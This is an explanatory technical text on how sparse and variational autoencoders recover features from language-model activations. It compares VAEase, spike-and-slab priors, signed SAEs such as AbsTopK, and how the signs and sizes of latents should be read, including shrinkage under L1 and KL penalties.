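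#### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns data that lie on several manifolds, which are smooth surfaces, flat or curved, such as a line (one-dimensional) or a plane (two-dimensional). If the model has at least as many latents as the sum of the manifolds' dimensions, then as s² goes to zero, the best solution reconstructs the data perfectly, and on almost every input the number of active latents equals the dimension of the manifold the input lies on. Lu and colleagues also prove that an ordinary VAE can't always do this, using a dataset of a line and a single point on it.

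The theorem determines how many latents are active on each input but not what they represent. In a four-dimensional subspace, any four decoder directions that span the subspace give the correct count. In the earlier example of composed features, the activation vectors fill part of a plane, so two latents should be active. Both the true directions and the diagonals meet this requirement.

The count does determine the directions in the simplest case, where features occur one at a time and the decoder is linear. Each feature then produces points along one line, and a single latent can reconstruct them only if its decoder direction lies on that line. In the triangle, with feature values of 1 and s² = 0.01, the VAEase loss is about 2.8 per input for the true directions and about 4.2 for two perpendicular ones, if all decoder directions have the lengths that minimize the loss. The ordinary VAE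 had a lower loss with the perpendicular directions. The gate reverses this order because it removes the penalty for latents that an input doesn't need, so sparsity can lower the VAEase loss.

A second theorem compares the number of local minima. For a known dictionary of m orthogonal directions and a single input, the VAEase loss has one minimum, apart from changes of sign, while a comparable SAE can have 2ᵐ. Lu and colleagues take this to suggest that VAEase is easier to train. However, in the theorem the model can adjust the lengths of the decoder directions to suit the single input. It can't do this when many inputs share a dictionary. If the length stays at 1 in the example above, the loss for an input without the feature has two minima, one with the latent off and a worse one with σ near 0.12. Training could therefore still leave a latent on when it should be off.

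#### Tests of VAEase

Lu and colleagues first tested whether each model used the right number of latents. They drew 500,000 points from three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space and trained models with 20 latents on them. For each subspace, they averaged the standard deviations of the VAE latents, or the absolute values of the SAE latents, and split the latents into active and inactive groups. They also trained models with 300 latents on about 2.1 million activation vectors from a Pythia language model.

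| | Active latents in the three subspaces | Average active latents, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 4, 4, 4 | unknown | |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 38.2 | 46.2 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 58.2 | 45.1 |
| TopK SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 30.0 | 45.1 |
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 87.9 | 48.0 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 22.5 | 39.5 |

As the theory predicts, the ordinary VAE used about 12 latents whichever subspace the input came from, and 12 is the total dimension of the subspaces. VAEase used the correct number of latents for two of the three subspaces and was off by one for the third. On a harder dataset with four curved manifolds of 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, VAEase used 5, 5, 11 and 11 latents, compared with 17 to 21 for the VAE and 20 to 39 for the L1 SAE.

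The TopK SAE in the subspace test could have only four non-zero latents per input, but its counts are 7 and 10 because it used different sets of four for different points in the same subspace. The test therefore measures whether a model uses the same latents throughout a subspace, and an SAE can fail it even when every individual code is as sparse as it should be.

The test also has no true feature directions to recover, because any basis of a subspace describes it equally well. It doesn't involve superposition either, since the three subspaces need only 12 of the 40 dimensions.

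On the Pythia data, VAEase had both the lowest reconstruction error and the fewest active latents. But the activation vectors have 512 dimensions, and a model with 300 latents can't have a separate latent for each feature if there are more features than dimensions. Lu and colleagues did not interpret the latents, and say that explaining language models was well outside the scope of their work. Using fewer latents doesn't show that VAEase's latents are better, because an SAE that absorbs "dog" into "golden retriever" also uses fewer latents than a correct SAE.

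Their experiments on images came closest to testing what the latents mean. For pairs of pictures, they counted the latents that were active for only one of the two. On pictures of clothing, the average was 0.68 for two items of the same type and 2.11 for items of different types. On handwritten digits, the averages were 0.31 and 0.49. The set of active latents is evidently related to the type of object, especially for clothing, although the model was not given the labels. This is far from showing that any one latent tracks a recognisable property.

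### Priors with mass at zero

VAEase keeps the Gaussian prior and changes what reaches the decoder. Another approach is to replace that prior with one that makes sparse codes more likely. The standard choice is a spike-and-slab prior, which sets a latent to exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise draws its value from a continuous distribution (the slab). The model in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) multiplies a binary switch by a real-valued strength for each latent, then sums the decoder directions weighted by these products. This matches the usual picture of a sparse feature, which is either absent or present with some strength.

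Such a prior removes the rotation ambiguity of the Gaussian VAE. If two independent latents are each non-zero 10% of the time, both are zero on 81% of inputs, exactly one is non-zero on 18%, and both are non-zero on 1%. A 45° rotation moves the codes with one non-zero latent from the axes to the diagonals, where the prior puts essentially no probability. A decoder that relied on the rotated codes would therefore fit the data worse under this prior, but equally well under a Gaussian one.

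The same reasoning works in superposition. Suppose that h = Wx without noise, that each feature sometimes occurs alone, and that no two directions lie on the same line. Whenever feature i occurs alone, h lies on the line through the origin along wᵢ, so that line contains a positive share of the data. Any other line through the origin contains essentially none, because inputs with several active features are spread over planes or larger spaces. With unlimited data, one could find every wᵢ by looking for these lines, however many features there are. The lines don't determine the length of wᵢ, or its sign if feature values are equally likely to be positive or negative. Two features with opposite directions share a line, so telling them apart requires feature values that are never negative.

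Real data make this much harder. In SynthSAEBench, about 34 features are active at once. If features were active independently, a feature would occur alone on about 6 inputs in 100 trillion. A practical method must learn from inputs with many active features and use the whole shape of the distribution. The argument shows that the information exists in principle, but it doesn't show that a VAE with this prior will find it.

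A prior can remove the ambiguity without a spike. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, also changes under rotation. *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery* (2012) describes sparse coding as a model with such a prior, usually solved by finding the most probable code. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used this approach to learn a dictionary with FISTA. Their success with 100 features in 47 dimensions shows that a non-Gaussian prior can be enough in a small case of superposition, but they did not train a variational encoder.

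#### Fitting an encoder to a sparse prior

The encoder poses a separate problem. *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) points out that the distribution of possible codes for one input can have several peaks under a spike-and-slab prior, but only one under the Laplace prior normally used in sparse coding. Suppose feature values in the triangle may be negative, and h points straight up with length 1. Then either feature 1 has the value 1, or features 2 and 3 both have the value −1. An encoder that describes each latent separately can't represent these as two alternatives, so it has to pick one or mix them. The Gaussian VAE showed that a restriction of this kind can also change which dictionary training favors, even if the likelihood doesn't favor one.

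Switching latents on and off also interferes with training, because gradient descent needs small changes in the encoder to have small effects. Some models approximate the spike. *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision* (2020), for example, describes it as a very narrow Gaussian around zero. Other models use a smooth substitute for the binary switch, which gives biased or noisy gradients, depending on how closely it approximates a real switch.

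Fallah and Rozell (2022), in *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, avoid the binary switch. Their encoder outputs a mean μ and a scale b for a Laplace distribution. The model draws a sample from this distribution, sets it to zero if it is within a threshold λ of the mean, and otherwise moves it towards the mean by λ. They prove that the result has a spike-and-slab distribution, in which the probability of a non-zero value is exp(−λ/b). During training they compute gradients as if there were no threshold, because the true gradients made the encoder's parameters shrink until training became unstable or the latents collapsed to the prior.

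Under this formula, the probability that a latent is non-zero depends on b and λ but not on μ, so someone reading features from the means may see a large mean for a latent that is zero on most samples. With a fixed threshold, the encoder can make a latent more likely to be non-zero only by increasing its noise scale. If the prior makes latents non-zero 10% of the time, the encoder needs a noise scale about 22 times the prior's to make one non-zero 90% of the time.

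Two techniques from Fallah and Rozell can ease this problem. In one version of the model, the encoder also learns a distribution over thresholds for each input, so it can lower the threshold λ instead of raising the scale b. They also draw several samples per input and train only on the one with the lowest loss, which favours samples that include the right latents. But a researcher would still have to read the scale and the threshold along with the mean.

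They report that their method outperformed VAEs with other sparse priors when the decoder was linear. They used 80,000 patches of natural images with 256 pixels each and a dictionary of 256 directions, so the dictionary had no more directions than the data had dimensions. Nobody knows the true directions for natural images either. The comparison is therefore good evidence that one can train such a model, but it doesn't test whether the model recovers features in superposition.

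### When noise selects the latents

Baker and Li's variational SAE keeps the Gaussian prior and uses TopK to set latents to zero. The figures below come from the current version of their paper, which differs from earlier ones. Baker and Li trained models with 2,048 latents on 512-dimensional activation vectors from a one-layer language model, kept 256 latents per input, and repeated each main comparison with 13 random seeds.

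With every variance fixed at 1 and no sampling, the model should behave exactly like a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty, the penalty on squared latent values described earlier. At first it didn't, and Baker and Li traced the difference to five implementation details, such as the initial lengths of the decoder directions and a gradual increase of the KL term at the start of training. Once they matched all five, the two models' explained variance differed by only 0.0003. Without this matching, someone could easily have mistaken the effects of these details for an effect of the variational method.

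Turning on sampling, with learned variances, cut the share of variance explained from 0.900 to 0.329. The noise accounts for about 96% of this loss by changing which latents TopK selects. In a trained TopK SAE without noise, the typical gap between the 256th and 257th largest values is 0.0001. The smallest standard deviation the code allows is 0.05, 500 times that gap.

Baker and Li passed the same token twice through another trained model, at a setting where explained variance averaged 0.47. They compared the two sets of selected latents by their Jaccard overlap, the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.109, compared with 0.067 for random sets. The two passes therefore shared about 50 of their 256 latents, while chance would give 32. In a single pass, 71% of the selected latents were not among the 256 with the largest means. Because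 the encoder applies a ReLU to the means before adding noise, 24% had a posterior mean of exactly zero and were selected only because of the noise.

Less noise helped but did not solve the problem. At the smallest standard deviation, the TopK model explained 75% of the variance, and the overlap between two passes was 0.29. A version with JumpReLU thresholds did better, with 78% of the variance explained and an overlap of 0.71, but a JumpReLU SAE without noise explained 92%. With more noise, the thresholds also failed to keep the number of active latents near the target of 256. At the highest noise level, only 122 were active.

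VAEase also adds noise to its latents, but the noise doesn't affect which ones are on. Its gate depends on σᵢ, which the encoder computes deterministically from h, so two passes over the same input turn on the same latents. Baker and Li suggest making the selection itself random in a form that training can take into account, or using a prior with mass at zero, but they tested neither.

These results make the variational SAE's posterior means an unreliable guide to the code that the decoder uses. To get the same code every time, a researcher would naturally turn off sampling and keep the 256 largest means. But on average only 29% of the latents that the decoder received in a sampled pass belonged to that set, so the decoder learned its directions from quite different codes. If a latent's mean closely follows a known feature, the encoder detects that feature, but the latent's decoder direction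 may not represent it.

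## What does the sign of a latent mean?

A VAE's posterior means can be negative, as two of the three were when only one feature in the triangle was active. The sign of a VAE latent is partly a matter of chance, so a negative value does not necessarily represent the opposite of a feature.

### Flipping a latent and its direction

Latent i adds zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction. Reversing the signs of both zᵢ and dᵢ leaves this product unchanged. The penalty is also unchanged, because an L1 penalty depends only on |zᵢ|, and the KL term for a standard Gaussian prior depends only on μᵢ² and σᵢ². The noise in a VAE is as likely to be positive as negative, so it doesn't break this symmetry. Both versions therefore have the same loss, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces. A VAE with 20 active latents has 2²⁰, or about a million, equally good versions that differ only in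 their signs.

Two VAEs trained on the same data can therefore encode the same feature as +0.8 and −0.8, and both encodings are equally valid. The sign has meaning only when someone compares the latent with something outside the code. In a toy model, one can flip the sign of any latent that falls as its matched feature rises. In a language model, one can look at the texts at either end of the latent's range, or at how dᵢ affects the model's output.

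The zero point can also be a convention, because many autoencoders subtract an average activation vector or learn a bias that does much the same. If a feature has the value 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.1. After subtraction, its value is 0.9 when the feature is present and −0.1 when it is absent, so a small, constant negative value may mean only that the feature is absent.

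A ReLU keeps latent values non-negative, so their signs can't be flipped. To reconstruct a non-negative feature with direction w, an SAE with a ReLU needs a decoder direction along w, because a direction along −w would require negative latent values. The data therefore determine the sign of the decoder direction, so a recovery score that ignores the sign of the cosine is appropriate for a VAE but too lenient for an SAE with a ReLU.

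### Two features in opposite directions

The smallest case of superposition has two non-negative features in one dimension, with h = x₁ − x₂. An autoencoder could represent h with one signed latent or two non-negative ones.

| True values (x₁, x₂) | h | One signed latent | Two SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.8) | −0.8 | −0.8 | (0, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
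| (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The two codes contain the same information, since the signed latent is always the first SAE latent minus the second. When both features are on, each code keeps only the difference between them. But the SAE's code is easier to read correctly. A value of 0.8 on its second latent shows that feature 2 is present, while someone who sees −0.8 on a signed latent named after feature 1 may conclude that feature 1 is absent and overlook feature 2.

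A linear VAE would merge the two features even if it had spare latents, because it keeps at most one active latent per dimension. That latent's posterior mean is proportional to h.

Toy networks often store features in opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues compared three ways to store two features in one dimension: keep only the first, keep only the second, or keep both in opposite directions and lose the inputs where they occur together. The best option changes abruptly as the features become sparser or their relative importance shifts. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, each learned feature took up about half a dimension over a wide range of sparsity, as it does when features form opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model.

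### Three meanings of a negative value

Even after a researcher chooses the sign of a latent so that positive values match a known feature, a clearly negative value can mean any of three things.

| Meaning | Distribution of values | Inputs at the negative end | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another feature stored in the opposite direction | Many values near zero, with a cluster on each side | Share a property unrelated to the known feature | Pushing h along −d acts like adding the other feature |
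| The negative end of a signed quantity | Often continuous through zero | Opposites of the positive inputs, with milder cases in between | Pushing h along −d moves the output steadily towards the opposite |
| Interference | Mostly small values on both sides of zero | Have other features in common, or nothing | Removing the other active features brings the value back to zero |

The distribution of values is most useful for recognising interference. In SynthSAEBench, the typical error in a dot-product reading is about 0.21 of a typical feature value, so a reading of −0.2 is within the typical error, while −0.8 would be almost four times as large. The distribution is less useful for separating the other two meanings. A signed quantity that is usually absent, such as the sentiment of a word, also gives many zeros with a cluster on each side, so telling the two meanings apart requires looking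 at the inputs.

An opposite feature differs from interference only in degree, because its overlap with the latent's direction is −1. In the triangle the overlap is −½, so when feature 2 is active with the value 1, it produces a reading of −0.5 for feature 1 and a reading of 1 along its own direction. If the dictionary has a latent that accounts for the input better than the negative value does, the negative value is probably interference.

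If interventions along d and −d have opposite effects, that doesn't show that the two ends of the direction are opposite values of one quantity. A network's output is approximately linear over short distances, so small, equal pushes along d and −d have nearly opposite effects for any direction d. To decide whether the two ends are opposite values, one has to identify which outputs change and check whether they are opposites in a sense that someone could name.

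### Negative values that a ReLU discards

Before the ReLU, an SAE's encoder computes a pre-activation eᵢ·h + bᵢ for each latent, and most of these are negative or small. Some are only leaks from another feature, like the two values of −½ in the triangle when only feature 1 is on, and these should be removed, as the ReLU does. In the opposite pair, the first latent's pre-activation is −0.8 when feature 2 is on. This value carries real information about feature 2, but discarding it does no harm as long as another latent's encoder direction points the opposite way along the same line.

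Reading the discarded values directly is risky. A bias of −0.3 turns a dot product of +0.2 into a pre-activation of −0.1, so a negative pre-activation doesn't necessarily mean that h points away from the feature. The decoder also never receives these values, so the reconstruction loss doesn't train the encoder to make them accurate.

### SAEs with signed latents

Some researchers let the decoder use the negative values. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that non-negative latents split contrasts such as male and female into two halves that look unrelated. They show that the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders each amount to a single step of sparse coding with a different sparsity penalty. All three penalties also require every latent to be non-negative.

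AbsTopK drops that condition from TopK and keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If an encoder outputs 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.6, TopK with k = 2 keeps 0.9 and 0.3, while AbsTopK keeps 0.9 and −0.6.

An AbsTopK code is equivalent to a TopK code from an SAE with twice as many latents, arranged in opposite pairs. Choosing the largest values among the pre-activations and their negatives selects the same entries as choosing the largest absolute values. With the same number of latents, AbsTopK therefore has twice as many directions as TopK, but half of them must be the negatives of the other half.

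Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. They also used the SAEs to steer two of the models by changing their internal activations. They then measured safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general knowledge on MMLU. In all four settings, AbsTopK did better than both other SAEs, by 0.4 to 2.2 points on HarmBench and 0.7 to 2.5 points on MMLU.

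The reconstruction result may not generalise. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AbsTopK reconstructed worse than TopK on Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2, and suggests that differences in training may explain the disagreement.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) uses learned thresholds instead of a fixed k. Each latent is off within a dead zone around zero and takes a positive or negative value outside it. The paper compares this design with a gated SAE, which has non-negative latents and computes whether a latent is on separately from how large it is.

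One experiment used synthetic data with truly signed features and measured how much the recovered values had to be rescaled to match the true ones, with 0 as the ideal.

| | Latents | Error, positive values | Error, negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAE | 128 | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| Gated SAE | 256 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Signed SAE | 128 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Two non-negative latents thus measure a signed quantity almost as accurately as one signed latent, so the advantage of the signed SAE is that it needs fewer latents. The reconstruction errors of the last two models differed by less than 0.1%.

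It's not clear that this saving carries over to language models. Wieciech and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE at three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With about 64 active latents per input, a signed SAE with 16,384 latents explained nearly the same share of variance as a gated SAE with 32,768, with differences between −0.008 and +0.022. But a gated SAE with 16,384 latents also did about as well, since doubling its width never raised the explained variance by more than about 0.001. Many of the extra latents were dead, meaning they never became active. Wieciech and colleagues present the match as support for the half-width design, but it doesn't show that each signed latent replaced two useful non-negative ones.

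Superposition also made signed latents less reliable. In a toy test with 16 opposite pairs in a plane, a signed latent could represent a whole pair when only one pair was active at a time. When two or more were active, fewer than 5% of the pairs had a single latent with the right direction and the right sign on both sides.

### Do the two ends belong together?

Zhu and colleagues illustrate their method with a latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. The example shows that a signed latent can capture a contrast, but not how often this happens.

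Wieciech and colleagues tested this in a blinded audit. They sampled 150 latents that were active on both sides, collected texts from each side, and removed all labels. Two language models then separately judged whether the two sides were opposites, related in some other way, or unrelated. The models agreed on 135 latents and judged only 2 of them to have opposite sides. One of the two had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other.

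The judges called the two sides unrelated for 64% of the signed latents, compared with 65% of random pairings of sides from different latents. The figure for AbsTopK latents was 59%.

The judges may have missed some real opposites. When both sets of texts came from the same side of one latent, they recognised a relation in only 75% of cases, and they found both sides at least partly interpretable for only 36% of the signed latents. But they correctly identified all four clear opposites that the researchers had included as a check, so I doubt they missed most of the real opposites.

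Ordinary interference probably doesn't explain why a latent's two ends can be unrelated, at least in the signed SAE with thresholds. Its dead zones were typically 7 to 12 standard deviations wide, which should block small leaks. More likely, training puts two features on one latent when this helps reconstruction, whether or not a person would call them opposites. Wieciech and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

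How often latents use both signs also depends on the type of SAE. At the same L0, 60% to 100% of AbsTopK latents took both signs often enough to measure, depending on the model and layer, compared with 4% to 77% of latents in the signed SAE with thresholds. A high share is therefore poor evidence that the language model itself represents many signed quantities.

The audit makes Wieciech and colleagues' intervention results harder to interpret. They set each latent to values near the positive and negative extremes of its usual range and compared the resulting changes in the log-probabilities of the next token. Their score is 1 if the two changes are exactly opposite and −1 if they are proportional and in the same direction. Signed latents averaged 0.83, while random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49 because pushing either way merely disrupted the model. They conclude that a signed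 latent works as a "bidirectional causal dial". The comparison with random directions shows that the model's output is sensitive to these latents' directions. But since most of the latents had unrelated features at their two ends, changing a latent's value usually replaces one feature with another instead of adjusting the strength of a single feature.

They also report that pairs of non-negative latents with roughly opposite directions scored between −0.38 and −0.71, and infer that such pairs do not form a single axis. That inference depends on how close the pairs were to exact opposites. If two decoder directions were exact opposites, raising the second latent would change h in the same way as lowering the first, and the pair would behave like one signed latent. The scores suggest that the matched pairs were not close to exact opposites.

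### When two latents are better than one

If the two ends are different features, each should have its own latent. Sharing a latent also reduces accuracy unless the directions are exactly opposite. Wieciech and colleagues show that if two equally common features never occur together and their directions have a cosine of c ≤ 0, the best single direction misses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared size. The loss is zero for exact opposites, a quarter for two directions in the triangle, and half for orthogonal directions.

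A non-negative SAE should learn two latents with opposite directions for a truly signed quantity if the quantity is dense, meaning that it is active on a large share of inputs, but only one if it is sparse. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this from the conditions for an optimal SAE. In the case analysed there, a dense variable does not need a third latent even if it has an unusual cluster of large values.

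Pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions are common in real SAEs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for them among latents active on more than 10% of tokens. For each pair, they multiplied the cosine between the encoder directions by the cosine between the decoder directions. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a product above 0.9. For opposed directions, a product that high requires both cosines to be below −0.9.

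The pairs probably reflect something in the language model. When Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by the dense latents from the activation vectors, a new SAE trained on the result learned far fewer dense latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* adds that the opposite pairs disappear in SAEs that select latents by absolute value, as one would expect if each pair split a signed quantity into its positive and negative parts.

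Someone who reads only one latent of such a pair sees half of the quantity's range. A zero could mean that the quantity is near zero or strongly negative. A sensible check is to look for a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, then read the difference between the two latent values as one signed number.

Even then, the sign may not have a fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model towards each latent and asked another language model which latent's example texts the output resembled. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. The researchers cautiously suggest that the direction may track which of several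 ideas is currently active. If so, we would have to interpret positive and negative separately for each text.

### A positive value can lower an output

The sign of a latent value also doesn't determine the sign of its effect on the network. A language model gives each possible next token t a score by taking the dot product of its final activation vector with a vector vₜ. Ignoring any later layers and rescaling, latent i contributes

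zᵢ(vₜ·dᵢ)

to that score. If zᵢ = 2 and vₜ·dᵢ = −0.3, the score falls by 0.6, which cuts the odds of the token by about 45% if the other scores stay the same. The same latent can raise the scores of other tokens at the same time.

Sun and colleagues found latents of this kind near the end of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores it raised most and the 100 it lowered most. In 114 latents, at least 90% of the tokens on one of these lists began with the same character. Some of these latents promote words that start with a particular letter and others suppress them, although all have non-negative values. A label such as "words starting with R" therefore leaves out whether the latent makes those words more or less likely.

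A later layer can reverse the effect again, for example if the latent activates a neuron that lowers the score of the token. Finding the overall effect requires changing the latent's value and observing the output.

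## What does the size of a latent mean?

A latent value of 0.8 has no meaning unless we know the length of its decoder direction, because doubling that length and halving the value leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Comparing the sizes of two latents therefore requires a rule that fixes the scale of both.

### Two kinds of unit

SAEs usually constrain every decoder direction to length 1, so a latent's value is the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction, in the same units as h. For an SAE trained without this constraint, multiplying each latent value by the length of its decoder direction gives the same measure.

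This unit describes how much a feature contributes to h, which can differ from the feature's value. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained toy networks with 160 features in 20 dimensions, each feature zero on 99% of inputs, and found that the directions had an average squared length of about 1.40. A perfect SAE with directions of length 1 would return about 1.18, the square root of 1.40, when such a feature has the value 1. In a language model the true lengths are unknown, so a latent that often reaches 5 might represent a property that is strongly present in the text, or one that the network stores along a long vector.

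The units also depend on how researchers prepare the activation vectors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, rescale every activation vector to length 1 before encoding it, so a latent's value depends on which other features are active. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions of length 1. If feature 1 has the value 3 and nothing else is active, its latent is 1. If feature 2 is also active with the value 4, h has length 5 before rescaling and the first latent is 0.6, although feature 1 hasn't changed. Baker and Li instead divide all activation vectors by one constant, about 25.5 for their layer, which preserves comparisons between inputs. Raw latent values from the two projects aren't comparable.

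In a VAE, the prior's variance of 1 sets the scale, because the KL term stops training from stretching a latent freely. The effect is easiest to see in the linear VAE, where each active latent follows one principal component. If the data have variance v along that component, the formulas of Lucas and colleagues give the decoder direction a squared length of v − s² and the latent a posterior variance of s²/v. The posterior mean is d·h/v, so its variance across the data is

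(v − s²)v/v² = 1 − s²/v

With s² = 0.01, a component with variance 100 gives posterior means with a standard deviation of 1.00, and a component with variance 0.05 gives 0.89. The first component's standard deviation is about 45 times the second's, but the two latents vary by almost the same amount. The lengths of the decoder directions reflect the difference in strength.

Measuring in standard deviations also makes rare features look strong. For example, two features might each add a vector of length 1 to h when present, along directions orthogonal to everything else.

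| | Present on half of inputs | Present on a tenth of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean when present | 0.98 | 2.83 |
| Posterior mean when absent | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Difference, times length of decoder direction | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The two features are equally strong and the second is only less common, although the first row alone makes it look almost three times as strong. The last row converts the difference between a feature's presence and absence back into the units of h, and both results are close to the true value of 1.

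### Two kinds of shrinkage

The last row of the table falls short of 1 because the KL term pulls the means towards zero. An L1 penalty also makes values too small, but in a different pattern. One feature is enough to show this. Suppose it has the true size a and its latent has the correct decoder direction, with length 1. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the loss for this input is

(a − z)² + λz

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = a − λ/2, or z = 0 if that is negative. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every value.

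For the VAE, take the version with its variance fixed at 1 and no sampling, whose KL term is half the squared latent value. With a weight β on that term, the loss is

(a − z)² + (β/2)z²

and the best value is z = a/(1 + β/2). This penalty divides every value by the same number.

| True size a | L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | KL penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.1 |

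The L1 penalty removes a fifth of the strongest feature's value, two thirds of the second's and all of the third's. This distorts comparisons, because the first feature is 3.3 times as strong as the second but its latent value is 8 times as large. The KL penalty removes a third of each value, preserving their ratios, so multiplying by 1.5 would restore all three. Adding 0.2 to the active L1 values would restore the first two, but you can't tell from the code whether the third, now zero, was originally 0.15.

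The KL penalty also favours spreading a value over several latents, as it did in the triangle. Baker and Li point out that a component of size c adds c² to the penalty if one latent carries it, but only c²/2 if two latents with the same decoder direction carry half each. In the example with a = 1 and β = 1, two such latents would each have the value 0.4, for a total of 0.8, so someone who reads only one would find less than half of the feature. An L1 penalty is the same however the latents divide the total, so it neither encourages nor prevents this.

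### Measuring shrinkage in language models

In 2024, Wright and Sharkey examined shrinkage in SAEs trained on each layer of Pythia-70M with an L1 penalty. They called it feature suppression and derived the same constant subtraction for a single feature. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the activation vectors.

However, a short reconstruction doesn't prove shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues show in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that imperfect reconstructions must be shorter than their inputs on average (in mean squared length), even when rescaling them wouldn't reduce the error. An SAE that misses a fifth of the squared length of h should produce reconstructions with about 89% of the original length, even without shrinkage.

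Wright and Sharkey's attempt at a repair is stronger evidence. They kept the encoder fixed so that the same latents stayed active, gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor, and trained the factors without the sparsity penalty. This reduced the reconstruction error by about 6%. Training the decoder as well reduced the error by about 9% and removed about 24% of the harm that replacing the activation vectors with reconstructions did to the language model's predictions. Latents with weak activations needed the largest factors, as the single-feature formula predicts. But frequently active latents also needed larger factors than rarely active ones, and the formula has no term for frequency. Adding λ/2 back to each active latent would therefore not have corrected these SAEs.

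Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that separates shrinkage from other errors:

γ = average of ‖ĥ‖² / average of ĥ·h

Dividing every reconstruction by γ minimizes the reconstruction error, so γ = 1 means that no common rescaling would help and γ < 1 indicates shrinkage. Strong features dominate this average. If the first two features in the table above have orthogonal directions and occur equally often, the L1 penalty gives γ = 0.78, even though the weaker feature has lost two thirds of its value. Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel. If two features both have the value 1 but their latents are 1.2 and 0.6, γ is exactly 1.

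### Separating presence from strength

An ordinary SAE encoder uses one number to decide whether a feature is present and how strong it is. The L1 penalty is useful for the first decision, because it turns latents off, but it biases the second. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated SAE computes the two separately:

z = [1 if g·h + b_g > 0, otherwise 0] × ReLU(r·h + b_r)

The gate determines whether the latent is on, and the second factor sets its value. The sparsity penalty acts only on the gate's input. The gate's step from 0 to 1 has zero gradient everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent can't train the gate through it. An extra loss term therefore trains the gate's inputs, with negative values set to zero, to reconstruct h as well. This term doesn't update the decoder, so the bias doesn't spread to it.

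In their standard version, g and r point in the same direction and differ only in length, which makes the gated encoder equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. Suppose interference often produces readings of up to 0.2. A ReLU encoder can remove them with a bias of −0.2, but a feature of size 1 then reads 0.8 and a feature of size 0.3 reads 0.1, as with the L1 penalty in the table. Multiplying the result by 1.25 would correct the first value but leave the second at 0.125. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.2 returns 1 and 0.3. The bias that removes interference can therefore make a plain ReLU encoder shrink values even without a sparsity penalty.

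Rajamanoharan and colleagues found γ close to 1 for gated SAEs on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B. For ordinary SAEs it was below 1, and it fell further as the L1 penalty grew. They then froze the directions of a trained ordinary SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality with gated SAEs. The L1 penalty evidently also makes the directions worse, which correcting the latent values cannot fix.

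TopK avoids the bias because it doesn't penalize size. To test this, Gao and colleagues recorded which latents were active for each input, kept the decoder fixed, and searched for the non-negative values of those latents that best reconstructed h. In ReLU SAEs the values rose on average, as expected if training had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs they moved up and down about equally. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* repeated the test on a toy network with 32 features in 8 dimensions, comparing SAEs with about four active latents each.

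| | Average change in active values | Reduction in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK SAE | −0.05% | 64.8% |

In the second row, the TopK values were right on average, but adjusting them individually still removed almost two thirds of the error, so many were too high or too low. The test also uses the values that best reconstruct h as its standard, and interference can make these differ from the true feature values.

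### Biases that remain

A threshold still removes weak features. In the example above, the JumpReLU encoder turns a feature of size 0.15 into zero. This also biases the average of the nonzero values upward. If a feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the encoder discards everything below 0.2, the remaining values average 0.6 instead of 0.5.

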